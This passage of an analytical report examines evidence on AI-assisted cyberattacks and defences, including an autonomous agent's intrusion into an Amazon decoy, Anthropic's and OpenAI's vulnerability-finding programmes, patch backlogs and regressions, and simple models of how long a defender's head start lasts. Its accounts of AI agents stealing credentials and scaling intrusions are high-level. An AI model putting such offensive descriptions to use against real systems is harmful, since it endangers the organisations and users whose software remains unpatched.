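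The fall in Mandiant's figure came before AI models could carry out intrusions, so AI agents did not cause it. The zero-day count shows no clear effect of AI either, since it was about 100 in 2023, higher than in either later year. It also includes only discovered zero-days. Breakout time fell sharply in 2025, but it had been falling for years, and an average over all intrusions cannot show how much of the latest drop came from AI. Each company also sees mainly its own customers' incidents, and these change from year to year.

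Amazon's series, which has the steepest fall since 2024, by a factor of about 11, measures attacks on AI software. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), attempts to exploit known flaws in such software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, while attempts against other technology rose by only about 80 per cent. AI systems have become attractive targets because they often hold cloud logins and give access to expensive computing power. A simple scanning program could have produced the whole trend without any AI, but the owner of an exposed AI server is in danger within hours whether or not attackers use AI.

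The same Amazon study contains better evidence of what an AI intruder can do. One visitor to a decoy carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It picked the right tool for stealing login details 348 milliseconds after reading the tools' descriptions, and its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous agent, because a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and a fixed script could not have used them. The reasoning is good, but it concerns one intrusion into a system that Amazon had built to be easy to enter.

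The FBI's three hours cannot be compared directly with CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, because the FBI counted from when the attacker chose a target and CrowdStrike from when the attacker first got in. Attackers can also move fast with ordinary tools. Microsoft's *Storm-1175 focuses gaze on vulnerable web-facing assets in high-tempo Medusa ransomware operations* (2026) describes a group that has relied since 2023 on remote-control programs that IT departments also use. MeriTalk reports that the security company Elastic found attackers used stolen logins an average of eight minutes after infecting a machine, but that average does not separate attackers who used AI from those who did not.

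The evidence that AI has increased the scale of attacks is more direct. ARTEX's operators could direct agents at hundreds of organisations within weeks. According to Amazon's records, the agents did the repetitive work of finding, testing and sorting stolen keys.

### Stolen passwords and old flaws

Sceptics can cite CISA's own bulletin, which says that the frameworks increase the speed and number of attacks but do not change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI official, made a broader claim in September, when he told CyberScoop that AI was "taking actors to the next level".

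The individual cases mostly fit CISA's description. The intruder in Sysdig's case used keys that a company had left in public. The South Korean financial institutions lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The agents in Tenable's example guessed passwords. Only the criminals in Google's case are known to have prepared an AI-built exploit for a zero-day, and their plan probably failed. ZeroFox likewise concluded that AI made sophisticated intrusions easier but didn't change the defensive priorities, with prompt patching and stronger logins still near the top.

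These cases cannot show what share of all intrusions depends on old weaknesses, because investigators tend to publish the unusual ones. But this bias strengthens the sceptical reading, since if even attacks chosen for their novelty relied largely on ordinary mistakes, the unpublished ones probably did too.

AI can increase the number of successful attacks without introducing new techniques, so the sceptics are less convincing if they conclude that it has changed little. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only simple automated scans. Agents make it practical to study a small organisation's home-made software, forgotten web addresses and old code. Suppose, for illustration, that a gang can examine 10 organisations a month by hand and breaks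 into three. If agents let it examine 1,000 and it succeeds with only 5 per cent, it breaks into 50 using the same techniques.

Faster attacks also make familiar weaknesses, such as slow decisions, more damaging. "An alert can arrive in seconds," Roth told Help Net Security, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. An agent that needs only minutes to steal data would be finished by then.

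For now the frameworks are easy to detect, and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to trigger decoys and other traps. That could change as attackers adapt, although Irregular's tests of Astra suggest that a stronger model would not necessarily make the frameworks harder to detect.

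## How far defenders have turned access into repaired systems

Many of the break-ins described so far used flaws that somebody could have repaired beforehand. Finding a new flaw makes nobody safer until people confirm it, report it, repair it and install the repair. The number of flaws found is the largest count across these steps and the easiest to publicise, but it is the least informative about safety.

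### What Mozilla and the partners fixed

Mozilla completed most of these stages itself. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's own engineers maintain Firefox, so Mozilla didn't have to persuade outsiders to make the repairs. The browser also normally updates itself.

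Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. About 400 were serious, meaning they were rated high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. Cloudflare's team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. By 22 May, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, and the total was more than 10,000.

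Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws had been independently confirmed or how many the partners had repaired, and its later totals cover only open-source software. There is indirect evidence of repairs. A Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected the number of its own patches to keep growing for some time. But these figures do not show what share of the 10,000 the companies had dealt with. Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data was "fishy". He was nearly right about open-source software, for which Anthropic had published figures, but outsiders cannot tell whether he was right about the partners' own products.

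### Reports without patches

Anthropic itself also used its models to search open-source projects. This table compares Anthropic's totals on 22 May, taken from its dashboard and that day's update, with those on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
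| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw reported by a model, before anyone checks it. The May figure covers Mythos Preview, and the November figure also includes other Claude models. "Patched" means that the maintainers have released a fix, which users may not have installed.

Findings pile up at two stages, and the first is before they are reported to maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate findings and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers, which left about 28,000 that nobody outside the company had examined. The firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those. Some of the other 4,100 or so were already known, and Anthropic lacked the capacity to report many of the rest.

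The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they examined, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious. The Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026) reports that most of the candidates its AI agents produced were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. The foundation checks whether a real attacker could reach each remaining flaw in an ordinary set-up, and whether the damage would justify the attacker's cost. It also maintains a list of known and rejected findings, because its agents would otherwise keep rediscovering them.

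Even a real flaw may be less serious than the model's rating suggests. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical. Aspen Digital later described all 1,587 as confirmed serious flaws, which overstates the number by about 45%.

The second backlog, of reported flaws without a known patch, is proportionally larger. By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports but had patched only 629 flaws. The share with a patch had doubled since May, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

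Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: most reports were recent, it was probably missing some unannounced fixes, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened, because the 90-day limit for everything reported by 22 May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches in November were for the 1,596 flaws in the May count, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known fix. The real share may be somewhat lower, since Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

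Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw also understates how long repairs take, because it can include only flaws that already had patches, and the easy repairs tend to come first. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and another 827 confirmed ones were still unreported.

Anthropic says independent human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. More reviewers would let it report faster, but unless maintainers also got help with repairs, the backlog of reported but unpatched flaws would grow. Companies that own their code can avoid much of this delay. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own software.

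### Sending a patch with the report

OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits also help maintainers with repairs. Their joint programme, Patch the Planet, opened in June to open-source projects that apply. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on each selected project, using OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers reproduce the evidence, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before a maintainer sees a report. OpenAI concedes that without this review, its models' false alarms would add to the maintainers' backlog. The engineers also write patches, which the maintainers can accept or refuse.

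By 22 June the engineers had proposed 64 changes and filed 51 separate issues, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Maintainers had merged 37 of the changes and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Some of the merged changes added tests or security tools, so not all 37 repaired vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits (2026) published a list of the items, which anyone can check against the projects' own records.

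The programme's dashboard showed 1,995 findings in 68 projects on 25 October, according to Exame (2026). The engineers or maintainers had written patches for 679 of them, and projects had accepted 466 of those patches. The other 1,316 findings had no patch yet. A finding is an issue that Trail of Bits counts as reported, whatever its severity, and Exame warns against treating every one as a confirmed critical flaw. Trail of Bits later counted 2,055 issues in 72 projects and 472 accepted patches, but the number of patches written was still 679.

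Most findings in this programme still have no patch, though projects had accepted about 70 per cent of the patches written. This suggests that engineers' time is now the scarce resource, even with a capable model to help them.

Maintainers quoted on the programme's website like the reports. One had received countless AI audits that year and found these the best, and another said most AI reports correctly identify a bug but misjudge the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they are weak evidence of what a typical maintainer thinks. Even among these favourable comments, one maintainer expected to need "a while" to get through all the findings.

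European agencies have reported fewer flaws but tracked some of them further towards repair. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes, according to OpenAI. CERT Polska found six in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. Operators still have to install the fixes on each router.

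ENISA also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions. According to their joint November report, maintainers had assessed 88 possible issues and confirmed 95 per cent of them, or about 84. This is good evidence of accuracy because maintainers know the code. But the figure covers only the issues they had assessed, and OpenAI's summary doesn't include the total number the models flagged or the number repaired. The review also used several frontier models, so the 95 per cent doesn't measure the accuracy of OpenAI's models alone.

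### Fixes that break something else

A patch that closes a flaw can also damage something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. After finding some regressions in its own work, Trail of Bits checked every patch its engineers had written and maintainers had merged. It confirmed 21 regressions in more than 130 merged changes (Trail of Bits, 2026). Sixteen broke a function, one slowed the software, four affected building or testing the code, and none broke a security protection.

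That is about one regression for every six changes, although several regressions may have come from a single change. The true number could be higher, because an AI agent searched for candidate regressions and found different ones in different runs. In one run it suggested 58, of which engineers confirmed 21. The review also left out fixes that maintainers wrote themselves from Trail of Bits' findings. Nobody checked a comparable set of human-written patches in the same way, so the figure doesn't show whether AI made the patches worse.

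1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a much lower success rate. The study tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact flaws, according to CyberScoop. The models produced a clean repair 26 per cent of the time on average when given background information that was only partly correct. The other patches left the flaw open, weakened security elsewhere or wrongly changed what the program did.

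Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI and so has an interest in the dispute, says 1Password's benchmark misrepresents AI patching. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because 1Password tested the patches that models wrote for six difficult flaws, while Trail of Bits counted changes that its engineers had reviewed and maintainers had accepted. A small organisation that installed a model's patch without expert review would be in a situation closer to 1Password's test.

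Automated tests alone are a poor substitute for that review. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged whether they would accept 296 AI-written changes. They rejected many that had passed the tests, in some cases because the changes broke other code or were badly written. However, the maintainers also accepted only 68 per cent of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so a rejection does not prove that a change is wrong.

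Trail of Bits has since given its agents a stricter procedure. The agents run the same demonstration of the flaw on the original code, where it must work, and on the patched code, where it must fail. They then remove the patch and check that the demonstration works again, which makes it less likely that an unrelated change had stopped it. A second tool searches for regressions. It produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than an ordinary agent with a one-line instruction, but it left some known regressions unconfirmed.

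Regressions also slow installation, because an administrator who has seen an update stop a hospital's booking system has good reason to test the next one longer.

### The load on maintainers

Open-source maintainers receive vulnerability reports from many sources besides Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company could spare them this work by restricting its own models. Each release of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities. That number is now approaching 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026), which cites figures from the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman. TechSpot also reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects.

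The kernel's figure counts repaired flaws, so its developers are at least turning many more reports into fixes. The kernel also has far more people to do this work than most open-source projects. Smaller projects can receive a heavy load of reports from one source. Of the vulnerability records that Anthropic lists by project, 13 concern wolfSSL, an encryption library, and 12 concern FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely. One of the wolfSSL flaws would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine.

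Fixing flaws in a hurry creates more work. In Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, Artem Tashkinov complains that incomplete fixes and regressions forced the kernel project to publish several releases within days. He describes "massive administrative fatigue" for the maintainers and those who distribute their software.

Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse that the administration announced in July, could remove some duplicate reports. It is reportedly based on an existing platform for coordinating disclosure. Aspen Digital wants it to work with Patch the Planet and similar efforts, most of which don't include the government or give maintainers a say in how they are run. Aspen Digital also notes that public accounts of Gold Eagle don't cover how anyone will check and prioritise the patches. Better coordination would save time, but each project would still need people to write and review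 the repairs.

### Old versions and slow installation

A fix in the newest version of a program often does not reach most of its users. Many organisations run older, "stable" versions that change as little as possible, because an upgrade may remove a feature or stop a device from working. According to Trail of Bits, about 95 per cent of installations of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, are stable versions. Somebody therefore has to adapt each security fix to the older code, which programmers call backporting. This work is often left to overworked volunteers or not done at all.

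Trail of Bits counted 337 catalogued flaws in the Linux kernel that, as of 18 September, had a fix in a newer version but not in version 6.18, a fairly recent stable one. Version 5.10, the oldest it counted, lacked 2,006 such fixes. These totals include many minor flaws and some counting errors, and they do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit. Still, at least 213 of the 2,006 were rated high or critical, and more than two-fifths had no rating.

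AI seems useful for this work because someone has already written the original repair. OpenAI's Codex finds the missing fixes, adapts them and runs tests, and engineers review the results. Trail of Bits estimates the human effort at about 30 minutes for a simple case and three hours for a harder one. At those rates, the backlog for version 5.10 would take between 1,000 and 6,000 hours to prepare and review, not counting regression testing and the maintainers' checks. By early November, the project had got 149 fixes into stable kernel versions.

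Organisations then have to install the updates. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to use has risen from 32 to 43 days, even though organisations should treat these flaws as urgent. If a maintainer releases a patch two weeks after a flaw is reported and an organisation takes the median time to install it everywhere, some of its machines stay exposed for about two months after the report. The larger number of patches may be one reason for the slowdown, but the figures don't establish the cause.

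Many organisations could not realistically install every security update faster. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 therefore requires civilian federal agencies to prioritise flaws based on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Other organisations could use the same criteria, but the directive does not bind them.

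### What a hospital can do with a model

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software of a hospital's scanner. Until the manufacturer fixes it, the hospital can separate the scanner from the rest of its network, if someone on staff knows how to do that without cutting doctors off from the images.

A model can help with parts of this, such as listing which machines run the faulty software or checking network settings. But Aspen Digital warns that giving defenders models without help checking the results would produce "noise without signal".

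Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". These often hold sensitive data or run essential services, but they underinvest in security, depend on old systems and lose specialists to better-paying employers. Security companies may be slow to help because they have little incentive to develop products for small customers with varied equipment.

### An Operation Warp Speed for cyber defence

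Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines quickly. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. Their programme would involve choosing whom to help first, turning models into usable tools, and getting those tools to the organisations that need them.

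They suggest that a government could start either with companies that reach many customers, such as cloud and managed security providers, or with services whose failure would do the most harm, such as water, energy, transport and communications. It should also consider how long a service would take to recover, since a power grid with good fail-safes may be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days. Shared software and network devices also deserve early attention, because one flaw in them can expose many sectors. Mandiant found that the four vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of networks.

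The two approaches can lead to different choices. Helping a provider with 1,000 small clients reaches more organisations, but a single pumping station may matter more to a city. Starting with the provider makes sense if its clients have similar equipment, while the pumping station may need its own engineers. The proposal has no formula for dividing money between them, which any programme would have to do.

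The second part, which Ee and Kraprayoon call translation, means adapting a model to a particular workplace and testing it there in stages. National laboratories could provide digital copies of control systems, so that a mistake would not stop a real pump. An American health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on such tools for hospitals. Governments could also give companies a reason to build these tools by promising to buy those that meet a set standard.

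Such testing is necessary, but it is slow compared with a head start of a few months. CSIS reports that AI has already sped up monitoring and some types of repair, but the strongest results still come from controlled tests or pilot projects. Turning access into repaired systems is therefore more likely to prepare utilities for later models than to protect them from those attackers have now. Simple uses, such as finding forgotten machines and out-of-date software, could come sooner because they don't change the control systems.

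For the third part, Ee and Kraprayoon want engineers to work inside the organisations, as the software company Palantir's engineers do with its military customers. They also mention a national service programme, modelled on AmeriCorps, to train people for this work. Patch the Planet offers some evidence for the idea, since it gave software maintainers patches as well as reports. But its skilled engineers have worked on about 70 software projects, whose maintainers already understood the code, and a small utility may have nobody who knows its systems that well.

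The main obstacle is the number of systems that need help. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and a week of help for each would occupy about 1,000 engineers for a year. Sending engineers to every utility is impractical in the time available, so most small utilities would have to get help through shared providers. CSIS wants Congress to pay for work by local utilities, smaller businesses and open-source projects. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that banks and pension funds also contribute, because they would lose money if the software they depend on failed. This funding would address a gap in both companies' programmes, which offer far more access to models than skilled labour.

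### Whether the results favour one policy

Maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported by November, while projects had accepted patches for 23 per cent of Patch the Planet's findings. These figures are a poor basis for comparing partner-only access with tiered access. Anthropic's figure comes mostly from its own search of open-source software and leaves out the repairs that partners made to their own products. Patch the Planet depends on one expert company working closely with OpenAI, so it resembles a partnership more than a scheme in which thousands of vetted users work on their own.

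The projects in Patch the Planet had also asked for help and received an engineer for a week, whereas Anthropic reported flaws to 680 projects, many of which had not asked for its help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have different strengths, and both companies changed models during the year. Anthropic counts vulnerabilities that maintainers have patched after a report, while Trail of Bits counts accepted patches for issues of any severity. If two groups report the same flaw, both may count its repair.

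In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into its tiers. This made the two policies even harder to compare, because any later repairs will come from a mixture of both.

The figures make it plausible that help with repairs matters more than how many people have the model. Mozilla and the Claude Security customers could change their own code, and Patch the Planet supplied patches, while Anthropic's reports often went to volunteers with little time. But this comparison is also weak, because well-staffed organisations probably fix flaws faster with any model.

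A fairer test would randomly assign similar open-source projects that had all asked for help to two groups. In one, a few chosen experts would search every project with a restricted model. In the other, each project's own vetted maintainers would use the same model. Half the projects in each group would also get an engineer to write patches, which would separate the effect of access from that of labour. After six months, researchers would count confirmed flaws, working fixes and regressions by the same rules. They would also sample users' machines to see how many had installed the fixes, a number that neither company's dashboard includes.

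## A simple model of what a head start is worth

Until someone runs such a trial, simple arithmetic can show how losing a month of head start compares with extra repair work. The illustrative calculation below does not come from a published study, and all its numbers are invented.

### Flaws closed before attackers catch up

Suppose defenders get a new AI model and attackers get an equal one L months later. Defenders find flaws faster than they can repair them, so only the number they fix each month, c, matters. Users then need I months to install each fix. A fix that comes out in the last I months of the head start is too late, because users are still installing it when attackers catch up. That leaves L − I months of useful repair work:

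flaws closed in time = c × (L − I)

Only accepted fixes add to c. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) distinguishes bugs, vulnerabilities, exploits and accepted fixes, which public debate often treats as the same thing.

Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and defenders fix 700 a month. If the head start lasts six months and fixes take two months to install, only fixes from the first four months are installed in time, so defenders close 700 × 4 = 2,800 flaws. Now suppose a developer admits many more defenders, and the extra accounts and answers help attackers catch up a month sooner. If the newcomers double the number of fixes each month, defenders close 1,400 × 3 = 4,200 flaws. If the newcomers only send more reports to the same busy maintainers, defenders close 700 × 3 = 2,100, fewer than before.

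To break even, defenders must close 2,800 flaws in three useful months instead of four. That requires about 933 fixes a month (2,800 ÷ 3), a third more than before.

| Case | Fixes a month | Head start | Closed in time | Fixed but not yet installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few partners | 700 | 6 months | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Wider access, twice the fixes | 1,400 | 5 months | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| Wider access, more findings only | 700 | 5 months | 2,100 | 1,400 |
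| Wider access, break-even | 933 | 5 months | 2,800 | 1,867 |

The required increase depends on how long installation takes. If L′ is the shorter head start, defenders must multiply their fixes by (L − I) ÷ (L′ − I). They would need 50% more fixes if installation took three months, and twice as many if it took four. If users needed only one month to install fixes, defenders could lose a month of head start and still close 2,800 flaws without any extra fixes.

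Nobody has measured how much wider access shortens a head start, so the lost month is an assumption. If wider access does not shorten it at all, every additional fix is a gain.

Installation time also differs greatly between organisations. A browser that updates itself may need only days, so its users benefit from nearly the whole head start. A hospital that needs six months to update a scanner gets nothing from a six-month head start, however many flaws the manufacturer fixes. By Anthropic's assessment, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of a little under five months. If their customers took 43 days to install fixes, which is the median for flaws already under attack, at most about three and a half of those months were useful.

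### What a fix gives away

The last column of the table shows a risk that the formula leaves out. When attackers catch up, users are still installing the fixes from the last two months, and attackers can use those fixes to locate the flaws, as Epoch AI did with Firefox. In the break-even case, defenders close as many flaws as before but leave 467 more exposed in this way. A third more fixes therefore makes up for the lost month only if users also install them faster.

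In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) include this danger in a mathematical game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker can either discover a flaw and write an exploit for it or work backwards from a published patch. Across the settings they tried, the patch route's share peaked at 21 per cent with one flaw and at 54 per cent with two, where the attacker could study the patch for one flaw while working on the other. The route disappeared when users installed patches within about two weeks.

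### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Closing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and used that flaw. In 2017, two research teams tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw, which specialists call rediscovery.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, draws on a private collection of zero-days and their exploits. The collection contained more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40 per cent were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times. A flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter stayed hidden for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or more, The Intercept (2017) reports, and developers did not fix severe flaws any sooner than minor ones. Outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a given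 stock within a year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used records of disclosed flaws and found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7 per cent overall. It ranged from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser in 2009–2017 to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system in 2016–2017. For both products, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. This may be because a new tool or technique leads several people to the same code at once.

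These rates are not directly comparable, because the RAND study followed secret flaws over time while Herr and colleagues looked at flaws somebody had already disclosed. The RAND figure could also be too low for this purpose. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's collection of flaws was small and perhaps unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public, not how often a hostile intelligence service found them and kept quiet. Brown, of the exploit supplier Exodus, disagreed about lifetimes and put the average nearer one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

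At these rates, attackers would otherwise have found between about 160 (at 5.7 per cent) and 610 (at 21.9 per cent) of the 2,800 closed flaws. Most of the repairs would have stopped no attackers, at least for a while. But if rediscovery is rare, it is also safer to keep a flaw secret while its maintainer works on a fix. In the RAND data, the risk of rediscovery over the first 90 days was below 1 per cent.

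AI could raise these rates considerably. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they may find many of the same flaws within days of each other. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models can repeat one another's discoveries, with very different results.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that the security company Aisle had found with AI, giving them the files that contained the flaws. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. In the runs where the models first received a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. Most of the 21 were in web applications, while nine of the 11 were in C, a language common in operating systems and other basic software. Aisle's staff ran the study, and the company has an interest in showing that small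 models suffice.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos in operating systems and a video program, all written in C. They told the models which files to read. The models found the right flaw in only six of 54 total attempts, and GPT-5.5 made five of those six finds. More often, the models settled on other suspicious code in the same file. The result may understate what current models can do, since the identifier listed for Claude Opus 4.7 is dated May 2025, which suggests an older model.

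Together, the experiments suggest that overlap is high for simple web flaws and low for subtle ones in basic software. They also give defenders a reason to use more than one model. In Aisle's tests, one attempt by each of the four leading models found about 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 from four attempts by the best model. Twelve attempts split across three inexpensive models found 70 flaws and cost $66, while the best model's four attempts cost $128. Partners who all use Mythos might miss flaws that an attacker with a different model would find.

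A low rate for each flaw is less reassuring when a system has many flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that more flaws exist than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so attackers can often switch to another. Suppose a company's network contains three of the 10,000 flaws, chosen at random. If defenders have closed 28 per cent of the total, the chance that all three are closed is 0.28³, or about 2 per cent. Closing 42 per cent raises that chance only to about 7 per cent. Even the best case in the table would therefore leave most such networks with at least one flaw open, which is a good reason to start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use.

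### Whether the flaws run out

The calculation also assumes a fixed total of 10,000 flaws, but programmers add new ones as they write code. If they add 200 a month, 1,200 appear during a six-month head start, and closing 2,800 reduces the total by only 1,600. If they add flaws as fast as defenders close them, the total does not fall.

Researchers disagreed about this long before AI could find flaws. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) reached a more hopeful result for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give unusual attention to security. They traced reported flaws through fifteen versions over seven and a half years to see when each entered the code.

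Sixty-one per cent of the code in the latest version had been there unchanged since the study began, and 62 per cent of the reported flaws dated from then or earlier. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old flaws were becoming less frequent, as one would expect if fewer remained to be found. New code contributed at most 33 reported flaws per million lines, a figure that could only rise as people found more.

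In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both became more secure over time, although developers did not necessarily write safer new code. Old code improves because people fix it, so a company that replaces much of its software each year benefits less.

Such studies can count only the flaws people have found. Fewer reports may mean that few flaws remain or that the rest are too hard to find with the available methods. Mozilla's 271 repairs in a single version of Firefox, a browser that had supposedly been getting safer for years, point to the second explanation. A better AI model can reveal flaws in old code that earlier methods missed, so the number attackers can find grows even if nobody writes new code. AI that helps programmers write more code could also add flaws.

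In principle a fixed system can still become safe. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove this for attacks on AI systems, and the reasoning carries over loosely to ordinary software. They assume a finite number of possible attacks, N, and a chance of at least ε that each round of testing finds any given unrepaired one. Repairs must also work and never come undone. The defender then covers every attack with probability 1 − δ after at most

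ln(N/δ) ÷ ε rounds, rounded up

For 10,000 attacks, a 10 per cent chance of discovery per round and 95 per cent confidence, that is 123 rounds. If the set of attacks keeps growing without limit, the defender eventually covers each attack but may never have all of them covered at once. Software rarely meets the other conditions either. A later update can undo a repair, and the queue of unrepaired reports shows that finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a prompt fix.

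### When both sides get better models

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, conclude that in both ground invasions and attacks through undiscovered software flaws, more investment by both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later.

To see how this might happen, suppose each side independently finds the same share of the 10,000 flaws and defenders repair everything they find. If the share is 10 per cent, attackers find 1,000 flaws and defenders have repaired 100 of those, which leaves 900 for attackers to use. At 50 per cent, attackers can use 2,500. At 90 per cent, they can again use only 900, because defenders have repaired 8,100 of the 9,000 flaws attackers find.

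The later advantage depends on defenders repairing the flaws they find. If defenders find 90 per cent of the flaws but have closed only 2,800 by the time attackers also find 90 per cent, attackers can use about 6,480. On this reasoning, giving everyone better models before expanding repair capacity could keep defenders in the dangerous part of the curve.

Landolt and colleagues also find that, in their game, upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and leaves the defender's losses almost unchanged. The defender has to build, test and distribute a patch, while the attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving the defender Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6 lowers the frequency to 0.26 and cuts the defender's losses by more than a quarter.

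The result supports a head start for defenders, but Landolt and colleagues did not measure the rates behind it. They asked GPT-5.1 to play five security experts and estimate how often each model would succeed at each step. They also held the speed of installation constant, so better AI could not help defenders with that step.

In the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), equal improvement can even do harm. Flaws wait in a queue for repair, and each attracts more attackers the longer it stays open. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they patch them, after allowing for newly arriving flaws.

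In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and have 0.20 of spare patching capacity. Each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. When the AI capability of both sides doubles, discovery doubles to 0.50, but the attackers' growth more than triples, to 0.55, because they recruit twice as fast and leave at the same rate. The average number of attacks becomes infinite, since a few flaws that stay undiscovered for a long time attract enormous numbers of attackers. No real flaw attracts unlimited attackers, so the infinite average is best read as a sign of very high losses. In a second version of the model, the attackers' interest in each flaw fades with time, which keeps the average finite.

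In the queue model, as in the simple calculation, speeding up the faster step helps little, and the best use of a fixed budget is to match the speed of discovery to spare patching capacity. Landolt and colleagues likewise find that testing and writing patches affect the defender's losses most. But in the doubled example, patching speeds up so much that discovery becomes the slow step. If AI makes repairs much easier, the assumption that defenders find more than they can fix will no longer hold, and wider access will also be valuable for the vulnerabilities it helps find.

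### How long a head start should last

Landolt and colleagues estimate how long a developer should hold a model back from attackers. For Mythos Preview, the best period was 24 weeks when the game included two flaws, and about half that with one. They warn against treating this as a precise duration, because the conversion from rounds of the game to calendar time is approximate. The result also depends on a cost of delay that they chose. They also assume the developer decides when attackers get the new model, but Z.ai released a comparable one in less than 24 weeks.

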